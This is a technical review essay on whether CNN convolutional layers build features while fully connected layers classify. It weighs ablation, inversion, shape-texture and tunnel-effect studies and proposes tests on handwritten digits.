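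Lee's division of roles would suggest the opposite. VGG-16 has two hidden fully connected layers that could relate distant features, while the deeper networks in the comparison, two ResNets and a DenseNet, have none. However, a network can use locations without any interaction between patches. If a loop at the top adds to the score for 9 and a loop at the bottom subtracts from it, each effect depends on location, but the effects are still added together.

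Rearranging an image also tests whether fully connected layers use the locations of features. Brendel and Bethge used a texture algorithm that creates a new picture with similar local features but without the original layout. It matches statistics of a network's hidden activity that record which features occur together but not where. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these pictures, though people found many of them very hard to recognise. This is fairly direct evidence about trained fully connected layers, because the network's own layers classified the pictures. The test may understate their use of locations, since the algorithm preserves the kind of features these networks compute. Brendel and Bethge note that the algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets.

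### Layout and shape in the fully connected layers

Fully connected layers do retain some information about layout. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet to turn its activity $\phi$ back into the original image $x$. Each of these networks, $f$, learned to minimise the average squared error

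$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The best possible answer is the average of all images that would produce the activity $\phi$. This average is a blur if the images show an object in many different places, but the object remains visible if it is always in roughly the same place.

The reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurry, and the error for the first fully connected layer was about twice that for the last convolutional layer. But all of these reconstructions kept the colours and rough positions of objects, even the one from the 1,000 class scores.

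An earlier method seemed to show the opposite. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, searched for a single image that produced nearly the same activity as the original. For fully connected layers, the search returned an image composed of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes the same result for three networks and concludes that these layers discard more geometric information than the convolutional ones.

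Both results can be right. If moving an ear changes the activity only slightly, a search for a close match may put the ear almost anywhere. A network trained on many images can learn to detect that slight change and put the ear back in its place. If so, locations can be recovered from fully connected layers but account for only a small part of their activity.

Even if feature locations can be recovered from a fully connected layer, the network doesn't necessarily use them to decide. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that images reconstructed from the class scores depended little on the five highest scores and mostly on the many low ones. Much of the output's information about the picture's appearance is therefore in scores that don't affect which class wins.

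Shape is a more specific test, because an object's overall shape depends on how its parts are arranged. Hermann and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. There were 16 shapes and 16 textures, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Linear probes of AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in 77.9% of the pictures and the texture in 65.6%. Shape accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers.

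Hermann and colleagues concluded that fully connected layers remove shape information. If these layers worked out the arrangement of features, shape should instead become easier to read there. Accuracy for shape also fell in ResNet-50 when the network averaged its last feature maps, which suggests that some of the shape information in those maps depended on location. However, a distinctive detail of the outline, such as the tip of a blade, might be enough to identify some shapes, so the probes didn't necessarily use the whole arrangement.

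AlexNet itself gave the right shape for only 19.3% of the pictures and the right texture for 32.1%. The probes had an advantage because Hermann and colleagues trained them on pictures of this kind, but the difference suggests that much of the shape information does not reach the network's output. Shape information also appears early in the network. According to *Shape or Texture* (2021), the estimated share of units that encode shape rises from 17.0% in AlexNet's first convolutional layer to 20.7% in its second, while the share for texture falls from 35.0% to 27.2%.

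### Tests of global shape

Several psychologists have gone further and argued that networks trained on photographs do not represent global shape at all. Baker, Lu and colleagues concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that such networks encode short edges and the relations between neighbouring ones, but not how these form a whole shape. Baker and Elder reached a similar conclusion in a later paper, *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. "Configural" refers to the arrangement of parts.

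Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a more favourable view in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. In their tests, networks trained only on photographs became sensitive to tiny variations in shape and predicted people's judgements of shape better than most earlier models did. The two views are partly compatible, because a network can detect small changes to an outline without relating distant parts of it.

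Whether a network uses the locations of features may depend partly on its training data. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Any small letter can form any other large letter, so a network can identify the large letter only from the arrangement of the small ones. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. ResNet-50 averages each feature map before its only fully connected layer, so its convolutional layers must have detected the arrangement.

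*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) found more evidence that later layers use the locations of features. The study scrambled features partway through CNNs during testing. Accuracy fell when features moved across the whole map, but much less when they moved only locally, so the damage came from losing the overall arrangement, not from scrambling itself. Accuracy fell most when the units before the scrambling had small effective receptive fields, which left later layers to work out more of the arrangement.

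How a network is trained on ordinary photographs also affects how much it relies on shape. Hermann and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 answered by shape when its answer matched either the shape or the texture. The share rose from 19.5% to 62.2% when they distorted colours, added blur and noise, cropped the training pictures less and trained for longer. Replacing the convolutional layers with attention, another way of combining information across positions, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

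*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, notes that models trained on much larger datasets have begun to show a more human-like preference for shape, but that networks still struggle with line drawings and silhouettes that people identify easily. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compare recent CNNs and vision transformers with people on three tests of geometric shape.

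Visual anagrams, pictures that show something different when their pieces are rearranged, come closest to the thought experiment with the circle and the bar. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that models differ in how they process whole shapes, so it would be too strong to say that vision networks in general ignore arrangement. However, these tests compare whole networks, so they can't show which type of layer makes a network sensitive to arrangement.

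### Testing the claim on digits

Handwritten digits are more like the circle and the bar than most photographs are. They have no colour, texture or background, and all ten consist of a few kinds of stroke. A 6 and a 9 differ mainly in where the loop is. We can therefore infer little about MNIST from the success of BagNets on ImageNet.

Digits also suit fully connected layers better than photographs do. MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a similar size, so a given position in the last pooled map corresponds to roughly the same part of the digit in every image. A unit can favour 9 over 6 by weighting a loop positively in the top two rows and negatively in the bottom two. Objects in photographs vary more in position and size, and training usually crops each picture at random, so fixed positions are less informative.

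Even so, the convolutional layers could detect the arrangement of features, since their largest receptive fields cover most of a digit. For Lee's claim to hold, digits must differ in arrangement, and the first fully connected layer must be the one that uses the arrangement.

Shuffling the 16 positions of the second pooled map would test this directly. As in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, all 50 maps of an image should move together, so that features at the same position stay together. There are three versions of the test:

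- Shuffle only at test time, to measure how much the trained network relies on locations.
- Freeze the convolutional layers and retrain the fully connected ones on shuffled maps, to find out whether the existing features are enough without their locations.
- Train the whole network with shuffling, to find out whether locations at this layer are indispensable.

The second version matters most for Lee's claim. A drop in the first version could mean only that the fully connected layers can't handle unfamiliar patterns, as Fan and colleagues' figure of 23.49% illustrates. In the third, the convolutional layers could learn to do what the fully connected layers did. For comparison, the experimenter should also retrain the fully connected layers on intact maps.

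If Lee is right, the retrained layers should make many more mistakes with shuffled maps than with intact ones. The extra mistakes should mostly involve pairs such as 6 and 9, which share strokes in different places, and rarely pairs such as 0 and 1. If the convolutional units already detect the necessary arrangements, the number of mistakes should stay close to the original 88. The experimenter should count the mistakes for each pair of digits instead of using the confusion index, and repeat the training several times because the counts are small.

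Artificial images could show whether the test works. One class would have a small circle near the top of the 28-pixel image and a short bar near the bottom, and the other would have their positions swapped. If at least 16 rows separate the shapes, no convolutional unit in the digit network can depend on both. A network trained on intact maps should learn to tell the classes apart, and shuffling the maps at test time should reduce its accuracy to near chance.

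## What happens when layers are removed, reset or retrained

Removing part or all of a layer is a blunter test than shuffling a feature map, which takes away one kind of information but leaves every layer in place. The result again depends heavily on whether the network is trained afterwards. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabled a quarter of the filters in one late convolutional layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. They did this in five copies of the network, choosing different filters in each. Before retraining, the copies' accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points. After one more pass through the training images, every copy was within one percentage point of the original network's accuracy.

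The immediate loss shows how much the trained network relied on those filters, but its recovery shows that they were not essential, because the remaining weights could take over their function.

### AlexNet with layers missing

Zeiler and Fergus removed whole layers from AlexNet and trained each reduced version from scratch on ImageNet. Layers 6 and 7 are AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers. The top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

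| Network | Layers with weights | Training error (%) | Validation error (%) | Top-5 validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Without layer 7 | 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 6 | 27.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 6 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 50.1 |

Losing the two hidden fully connected layers costs about as much as losing two convolutional layers, although the fully connected pair holds about 54 million weights and the convolutional pair only about 2 million. Losing all four is much worse than the two separate losses would suggest. Applied to top-5 errors, the interaction measure $I$ gives

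$$50.1 - 22.4 - 22.1 + 18.1 = 23.7$$

If the two increases in error added up, the four-layer network would have an error of 26.4%. So after retraining, either pair of layers can make up for most of the other's absence. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more than any particular section of the network.

Without layers 6 and 7, the only fully connected layer left is the output layer, which adds up evidence from the 9,216 values it receives. Any combining in the strict sense must then happen in the convolutional layers. The network still ranks the correct class in its top five for 77.6% of the images, which counts against a fixed division of labour between convolutional and fully connected layers.

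A defender of Lee's account could attribute the 50.1% error to smaller receptive fields instead of reduced depth, but the BagNets' results fit the depth explanation better. Removing layers 3 and 4 shrinks the receptive fields after the last pooling step from 195 pixels to 131, in images 224 pixels wide. The convolutional units in the four-layer network therefore cover less of the image, and no hidden fully connected layer remains to relate distant features. However, the best BagNet had a top-5 error of only 12.4% with receptive fields of 33 pixels, and BagNets are about as deep as a ResNet-50.

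The four-layer network also misclassified 71.1% of its training images, so its problem was learning the task, not generalizing to new images. A bad training run could produce a similar figure, and Zeiler and Fergus report only one result per network, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

The training errors suggest that the two pairs of layers were useful for different reasons. The network fitted even its training images less well without layers 3 and 4. Removing layers 6 and 7 made it fit those images better but do worse on new ones, the usual sign of memorising. Zeiler and Fergus applied dropout to layers 6 and 7, silencing a random half of their units at each training step to discourage memorising. Removing the layers may have removed this safeguard too, so part of the four-point loss may have come from that rather than from losing the layers' ability to combine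 features. However, the table gives exactly the same training error with and without layer 6, so one of those figures may be a copying mistake.

Fully connected layers looked far more important in an experiment with very little training data. In *From Pixels to Sentiment*, Campos, Jou and Giró-i-Nieto (2016) adapted an ImageNet-trained CaffeNet, the version of AlexNet mentioned earlier, to judge whether a picture from Twitter conveys a positive or negative feeling. They used 880 pictures on which five annotators had all agreed. The complete network was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% without one of its two hidden fully connected layers and 65.1% without both.

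The last figure probably reflects a problem with training. A separate linear classifier on the last pooled convolutional output also reached 78.4%. The network without hidden fully connected layers is a linear classifier on the same 9,216 values, and its convolutional layers can still adjust, so it should have done about as well. The separate classifier probably had one advantage, because it seems to have used activity from a network adapted with its fully connected layers in place. Campos and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth before the network without hidden layers would train at all. They suspected that going from 9,216 values to two in one step is too abrupt. A hidden fully connected layer can therefore help by making a network easier to train, regardless of what the layer computes.

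### Doing without fully connected layers

All of Zeiler and Fergus's networks kept a fully connected output layer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, replaced that layer as well. The last convolutional layer of their networks has one 1 × 1 filter per class, which computes a score for that class at every position. The networks then average each class's scores over all positions and apply a softmax. The averaging comes from an earlier design called Network in Network.

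On CIFAR-10, the best network from Springenberg and colleagues had an error of 9.08% with about 1.4 million parameters when trained without altered copies of the images. Two other leading designs, Network in Network and Maxout, had errors of 10.41% with about a million parameters and 11.68% with more than six million. Springenberg and colleagues also tried replacing the 1 × 1 filters with fully connected layers. They reported that these versions were consistently 0.5% to 1% worse, but did not give the individual results.

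Springenberg and colleagues trained a larger version of their all-convolutional network on ImageNet, with 12 convolutional layers and fewer than 10 million parameters. Its error was 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet, which has about six times as many parameters. The all-convolutional network has four more layers with weights than AlexNet, so greater depth may again have made up for the missing fully connected layers. Springenberg and colleagues say that for convolutional layers to replace fully connected ones, units in the last convolutional layers must cover enough of the image to recognise the object.

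"No fully connected layers" can mean less than it seems to. If $x_p$ is the vector of feature values at position $p$, and there are $N$ positions, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_p (W x_p + b) \;=\; W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p x_p\Big) + b$$

The left side is a 1 × 1 convolutional layer followed by averaging. The right side is averaging followed by a fully connected layer, which is how a ResNet ends. Both give the same scores. Springenberg and colleagues put a ReLU between the scoring and the averaging, so the two aren't exactly equivalent in their networks, but the output step still resembles a ResNet's. The main difference from AlexNet is that their networks have no hidden layers with a separate weight for every feature at every position. The experiment is therefore evidence that position-specific weights are unnecessary for these photographs, and weaker evidence about fully connected output layers.

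*Fix your classifier*, by Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), went after the output layer itself. The proposal was to give its weight matrix fixed values that never train. Any orthogonal matrix would do, meaning one in which each class has a direction at right angles to every other class's direction. A Hadamard matrix has this property and contains only 1 and −1. For four classes, its rows are

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,1,-1),\quad (1,1,-1,-1),\quad (1,-1,-1,1)$$

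The dot product of any two rows is zero. The earlier layers then have to learn activity patterns that point in the direction assigned to the right class.

Qian, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?*, compared these fixed layers with no output layer at all. In the version without one, the average of the first feature map is the score for the first class, the average of the second map is the score for the second class, and so on. The last convolutional layer therefore needs at least as many maps as there are classes. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

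| Network and task | Learned output layer | Fixed orthogonal | Fixed Hadamard | No output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, 64 classes of CIFAR-100 | 73.94 | 73.92 | 73.97 | 74.25 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.61 | 76.68 | 75.84 | 76.90 |
| ResNet-18, 512 ImageNet classes | 77.87 | 77.29 | 76.33 | 77.59 |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 69.76 | 66.48 | – | – |
| MobileNet-v2, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 71.88 | – | – | 71.03 |
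| ShuffleNet-v2, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 60.55 | – | – | 53.06 |
| ShuffleNet-v2, 100 ImageNet classes | 72.94 | – | – | 74.42 |

Removing the output layer usually lowered accuracy by less than a point. The large exception was ShuffleNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices, which lost 7.5 points on the full ImageNet task. The output layer held about three quarters of the network's 1.3 million parameters. Qian and colleagues think the remaining network was too small for 1,000 classes, since removing the layer did not lower accuracy with 100. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the lost parameters back to the convolutional layers. Another possible reason is that a feature map used as the score for one class can't also represent a feature that many classes share.

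A learned output layer may also help when classes are similar. Qian and colleagues adapted four ImageNet networks to distinguish 196 kinds of car. Without an output layer, three of the four lost 1.6 to 2.2 points, while ResNet-50 gained half a point. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, the same three networks lost 0.3 to 1.4 points.

Qian and colleagues concluded that the output layer contributes little to accuracy. This is true in the sense that a network trained without the layer usually does about as well, but an ordinary trained network depends on its output weights, and replacing them with random ones would reduce its accuracy to chance. When the layer is absent from the start, training turns the last convolutional layer's maps into class scores, so that layer does what the standard account assigns to a fully connected one.

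### When more fully connected layers help

Basha and colleagues approached the question from the other side by adding hidden fully connected layers to networks with 5, 10 and 13 convolutional layers. For each network and dataset, they tried different numbers and sizes of layers and reported the most accurate version. Each cell gives the number of hidden fully connected layers in that version and its accuracy:

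| Dataset | 5 convolutional layers | 10 convolutional layers | 13 convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 (90.77%) | 2 (92.29%) | 1 (92.22%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 (69.21%) | 1 (62.28%) | 0 (66.98%) |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 3 (50.1%) | 1 (41.84%) | 0 (40.27%) |
| Colon cancer cells (4 classes) | 2 (82.53%) | 1 (84.89%) | 1 (84.94%) |

The shallowest network always did best with two or three hidden fully connected layers, and the deepest never needed more than one. Basha and colleagues attribute this to shallow networks having less abstract features and smaller receptive fields. Their explanation could apply, because a unit in the last convolutional layer of their shallowest network depends on a region about 22 pixels wide in an image 35 pixels wide.

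The size of the benefit is much less certain. On CIFAR-10, the shallowest network scored 44.29% with only an output layer and 88.67% after Basha and colleagues inserted a hidden layer of ten units. The likelier explanation is that the original version trained badly, because every added layer came with batch normalisation and dropout, and ten units can hardly double a network's accuracy by combining features in richer ways. The best of the 20 versions they tried scored only 2.1 points higher than the ten-unit version, and they picked it by its accuracy on the same images used for the reported results. In the deepest network, adding the best hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.17 points. Two of that network's other scores, 89.2% and 89.23%, are identical to the shallowest network's scores for the same layer sizes, which looks like another copying mistake.

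The shallowest network beat both deeper ones on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, by more than eight points on Tiny ImageNet. This is surprising given Zeiler and Fergus's emphasis on depth. Basha and colleagues attribute it to the small number of training images per class, which they think suits networks with fewer convolutional layers. The deeper networks also pool their maps down to a single position, while the shallow one keeps 13 × 13 positions. That spatial layout may have helped its fully connected layers, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of the other differences between the networks.

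Adding fully connected layers did not help a network classify photographs of the retina, although it should have if these layers are needed to make up for small receptive fields. In *The relationship between Fully Connected Layers and number of classes*, Ram and Reyes-Aldasoro (2020) used two convolutional layers on images 2,000 pixels wide, which gave final receptive fields of only 33 pixels. They varied the number of fully connected layers from two to six, including the output layer. The number made little difference when the network distinguished healthy eyes from those with cataracts. With a third class, training accuracy fell from 77% with two layers to 34% with six. With four classes, it was 74% with two layers, but the networks with three, four and six gave the same answer for every image.

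These are failures to train, since accuracy collapsed even on the training images. Some of the added layers had only eight units, and the results were erratic, with the network with five fully connected layers still reaching 53% on four classes. Ram and Reyes-Aldasoro show that adding fully connected layers to a shallow network can easily make it worse, but for these reasons they don't refute the receptive-field explanation.

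### Damage to a trained network

Meyes and colleagues also damaged a small digit network with no convolutional layers. It takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image directly into a fully connected layer of 20 units, followed by layers of 10 and 10, and classifies 94.64% of the test images correctly. They removed each of the 20 first-layer units in turn without any retraining. Five of the results show how much the units differed:

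| Unit removed | Overall loss (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly affects 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly affects 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect on any digit |

Meyes and colleagues inferred that unit 12 represents features shared by several digits. If so, for some digits that look alike, a fully connected unit that receives raw pixels does what Lee's account assigns to convolutional layers. But the loss of accuracy from removing the unit establishes only that the network relied on it for the affected digits. The layer has 20 units, so removing any unit the network uses heavily will do a lot of damage.

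Removing pairs of units revealed some redundancy. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it still recognised when either was removed alone. Removing unit 3, by contrast, improved recognition of fives. This may be because training reduces the total error over all digits, so it can settle on weights that misclassify a few fives but get a larger number of other digits right.

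Resetting a unit's weights to their values before training would show whether training had made them useful. Meyes and colleagues did something similar when they compared each unit's incoming weights before and after training. In 20 networks with different starting weights, the more the distribution of a unit's weights had changed, the more important the unit tended to be. Unit 6 was one of four units whose distribution had not changed significantly, and removing any of the four did little harm. This correlation does not establish whether the changes made the units important. Comparing distributions would also miss changes that only swapped a unit's weights with one another.

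Zeiler and Fergus reset all seven hidden layers at once and then retrained them. With 30 images per class from Caltech-101, the reset network reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for a network that kept its ImageNet weights and trained only a new output layer. With 15 images per class, the figures were 22.8% and 83.8%. The ImageNet weights clearly helped, and training on a small dataset could not replace them. Because they reset the convolutional and fully connected layers together, the experiment can't separate how much each type contributed to the difference.

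Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters from each of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers in turn. Each group consisted of one filter and those with the most similar weights, up to 10% or 25% of the layer. Removing similar filters together makes it less likely that a near-copy will compensate for a missing filter. Removing filters from the layers numbered 33 and 46 did the most damage. The numbering appears to include normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps, which would make these the 11th and 15th convolutional layers. Removing a quarter of the filters from layer 40, which would be the 13th convolutional layer, made little more difference than removing a tenth.

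Meyes and colleagues expected the early layers to matter most, because their features are thought to be useful for many classes. They suggest that other filters duplicate those features, while layers 33 and 46 contain features that no other filters duplicate. Whatever the reason, two convolutional layers close together in the same network can differ greatly in importance, and assuming that all convolutional layers have the same role does not explain this difference.

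The effects also differed by class. Damage to the 3rd and 7th convolutional layers hurt one ImageNet class more than average, while damage to the 11th hurt it less than average. A few classes improved when filters were removed, mostly when the removals were small and from layers that mattered little overall. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* offers a possible reason for these differences. Agrawal and colleagues ranked the 256 filters in their network's fifth layer by their weights in a linear classifier, then counted how many a new classifier needed to reach 90% of the full score. It needed 15 filters for people and 20 for cats, but 100 for cows and for sofas. Removing a given filter could therefore severely hurt recognition of one class without affecting another.

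Meyes and colleagues silenced a filter by setting its weights and bias to zero, but this may not have fully silenced it, because their VGG-19 has batch normalisation after each convolution. Unless the experimenter changes that step too, it turns the zeros into a constant, which can pass through the ReLU and disturb later layers. Part of the performance loss could then come from the constant rather than the missing feature. They also left the three fully connected layers of VGG-19 intact, so we can't tell from the study which layer type the network relies on more.

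Retraining largely erased the differences. Meyes and colleagues kept the layers before the damage fixed and let the later ones adapt. They then repeatedly removed a random quarter of the filters and retrained the network, until about 80% of one layer was gone. Even for layers 33 and 46, top-5 accuracy returned to within four points of the original. Most of the filters in those layers were therefore dispensable, even though the layers were important to the trained network.

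### Retraining only the last layers

The recovery experiment left the early layers alone and trained the rest. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar with an undamaged network and a new task. They used R-CNN, a system that proposes regions of a photograph and has a CNN classify each one. The CNN was their AlexNet-type network, already trained on ImageNet. They adapted it to find objects in PASCAL photographs, in one version by training every layer and in another by training only fully connected layers 6 and 7. The scores are mean average precision:

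| Training on PASCAL | About 13,000 labelled objects | About 37,000 labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet features only) | 45.5 | – |
| Layers 6 and 7 only | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| All layers | 54.1 | 59.2 |
| All layers, from random weights | 40.7 | 52.3 |

With the smaller set, retraining only the two fully connected layers improved the result by 7.8 points, compared with 8.6 for retraining the whole network. With the larger set, the gains were 10.5 and 13.7 points. Most of the improvement was possible with the old convolutional features, but keeping them limited the network more when there was more data. Agrawal and colleagues describe adaptation to small datasets as a "rewiring" of the fully connected layers.

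A measure of class selectivity had given them reason to expect this. For each filter or unit, they took the images that activated it above a threshold and calculated how mixed the classes of those images were. Adapting the whole network to PASCAL changed this measure significantly only in layers 6 and 7. But features can change without altering selectivity, and the gain from training all the layers on more data suggests that changing the convolutional layers could also help.

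These figures could reflect the type of layers 6 and 7, their depth or their size. Both layers are fully connected, but they are also the last hidden layers, and retraining them adjusts about 54 million parameters. Agrawal and colleagues did not run the opposite experiment, in which layers 6 and 7 stay fixed and the convolutional layers adapt. Without it, we can't separate these effects or conclude that fully connected layers hold the decision and convolutional layers the features.

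Adding a layer to the end of a network is less reliable than retraining the existing layers. Campos and colleagues kept all of CaffeNet, including the output layer that scores 1,000 kinds of object, and added a new two-unit layer on top. Accuracy on the Twitter pictures was 79.5%, compared with 81.7% when they replaced the old output layer, a difference within the margin of error. When they tried this with a network that had learned to recognise emotional concepts such as "nice car", accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.2%. They suspect that the old output layer, which was rarely right about its own 4,342 concepts, passed on poor information.

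### Testing Lee's advice on repairs

Lee suggested adding filters to a convolutional layer that confuses two classes, and retraining or adding layers where a fully connected layer performs poorly.

More filters can help in general. Zeiler and Fergus changed the layer sizes in their improved version of AlexNet:

| Change | Training error (%) | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 38.4 |
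| More filters in layers 3, 4 and 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Twice as many units in layers 6 and 7 | 22.0 | 38.8 |
| Both | 10.0 | 38.3 |

Adding filters brought a gain of about a point, adding fully connected units brought none, and adding both mostly made the network better at memorising. There is no evidence here that the gain went to classes that the enlarged layers had confused. A shortage of filters is also an unlikely cause of confusion in a large network, since VGG-19 did nearly as well with a fifth of one layer's filters in Meyes and colleagues' recovery experiments. Retraining existing filters may work just as well as adding more. After Agrawal and colleagues adapted their network to PASCAL, a classifier needed only 50 of the layer's filters for cows instead of 100. Lee's advice is more plausible for a digit network with layers of 20 and 50 filters, which has fewer to spare.

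The advice to retrain a fully connected layer runs into a mathematical difficulty. Let $L$ be the training error as a function of the convolutional weights $\theta_c$ and the fully connected weights $\theta_f$. If training has reached a minimum, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_c} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = 0$$

Holding $\theta_c$ fixed and continuing to train $\theta_f$ on the same images then changes nothing. Retraining the output layer from random weights doesn't help either, because its training problem is convex, like a linear probe's. Starting from random weights could help with a hidden fully connected layer, which may have reached a poor solution, or with a network whose training stopped too early.

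Agrawal and colleagues' gains came from a new task with new labels. The closest equivalent for digits would be to retrain the fully connected layers on a different mix of images, such as one with many more hard-to-distinguish 4s and 9s. This might make the network worse at recognizing other digits, just as Meyes and colleagues' network got worse at fives while otherwise improving. The experimenter would therefore have to count mistakes across all ten digits, not just for 4s and 9s.

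The evidence most directly supports adding fully connected layers, but only to shallow networks. Basha and colleagues' results suggest that this might help Lee's digit network, which has two convolutional layers, but would bring little or no benefit to a network as deep as Lee's ResNet44. Ram and Reyes-Aldasoro's failures are a reason to check that the enlarged network still fits its training images.

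Lee advises choosing a repair according to the layer in which two classes are confused, but none of these experiments did so. The digit network would allow such a test, though a repair to one layer can also enlarge another. Doubling the second convolutional layer from 50 to 100 filters adds 25,050 parameters to that layer. It also doubles the flattened output to 1,600 values, which adds 400,000 weights to the first fully connected layer. Either change might cause an improvement. For a fair comparison, the experimenter could keep the 50 filters and add 524 units to the first fully connected layer, which increases the total number of parameters by almost the same amount.

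Both versions should then train from several random starting points, alongside unchanged networks trained for just as long. If Lee is right, extra filters should mainly help distinguish pairs such as 4 and 9, which often differ only in whether the top is open or closed, and extra fully connected units should mainly help with pairs such as 6 and 9. Since Trencseni's network mistook only seven 9s for 4s, the test would need many training runs or a harder set of digits.

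## Where the division of labour falls in deep networks

The change from building features to sorting images by class need not come where convolutional layers give way to fully connected ones. In VGG-19, the convolutional layers end at layer 16 of 19, but Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found the change at layer 7. They also found such a change in a network with no convolutional layers.

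### The extractor and the tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19, a 34-layer ResNet and a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers of 1,024 units. All the images were 32 × 32 pixels and came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CINIC-10, a larger collection that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10's ten classes. For every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the true labels. They then noted the layer at which the probe's accuracy passed 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy:

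| Network | Layers | Images | 95% reached at layer | 98% reached at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

(A second set of results in the same paper puts some of these points one or two layers later.)

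Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining ones the tunnel. Probe accuracy improves little inside the tunnel, but the activity keeps changing. Its numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies, falls to about the number of classes. This count includes every direction with more than a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one. In VGG-19, the patterns for each class draw together while the class centres move apart. For the fully connected network, the researchers also compared layers using CKA, a score that is high when images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The early layers differed considerably from one another, while the tunnel layers were much alike.

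A network can change from building features to sorting them without changing layer type. In VGG-19, the change comes at layer 7, and nine more convolutional layers follow. In ResNet-34, only the output layer is fully connected, so the hidden layers before and after the change are all convolutional. The fully connected network makes the same change at layer 4.

The boundary is approximate. If a network is right 93% of the time, a probe at the boundary, with 95% of that accuracy, is right about 88% of the time, so it might make 12 mistakes per 100 images where the network makes seven. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the stricter threshold moves the boundary by nine layers, which suggests a gradual change. Scoring the probes against the true labels also doesn't show whether they repeat the network's own mistakes, so the decision may not be in place until a later layer.

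Small images also make convolutional and fully connected layers less distinct. With images this size, the last four convolutional layers in the standard VGG-19 design would work on 2 × 2 maps, where a padded 3 × 3 filter centred on any position covers the whole map. These layers share weights between positions, but each output can draw on the entire map, as in a fully connected layer. However, the maps at layer 7 still measure 8 × 8, so the change comes before the maps shrink to 2 × 2.

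Receptive field size doesn't explain where the split falls in all three networks. It might explain the split at layer 7 in VGG-19, where receptive fields are 32 pixels wide at layer 6, the same as the image, and 40 at layer 7. By an extension of Lee's reasoning about reach, a network builds features until its units cover the whole object, and sorts afterwards. But in the fully connected network, every unit depends on the whole image from the first layer, and the split comes at layer 4. ResNet-34's receptive fields are as wide as the image by layer 7, but its split on CIFAR-10 comes at layer 20.

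### Needed by the network, but replaceable

The network's performance depends on what the tunnel's layers learn, even though probes gain little there and the layers' weights change much less during training than the extractor's. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset these weights to their values before training, performance deteriorated badly.

By contrast, VGG-19s trained with fewer convolutional layers did about as well as the original unless they were shorter than its extractor. The trained network relies on its tunnel, but a network trained without one can still learn the task. This would make sense if the output layer has adapted to the patterns the tunnel produces. A reset changes those patterns, but a shorter network can learn an output layer that suits its own.

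Within the first 75 training steps, the rank in VGG-19's deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes and stayed there. A small change in weights may therefore be enough to form a tunnel, and undoing that change removes something the later layers depend on.

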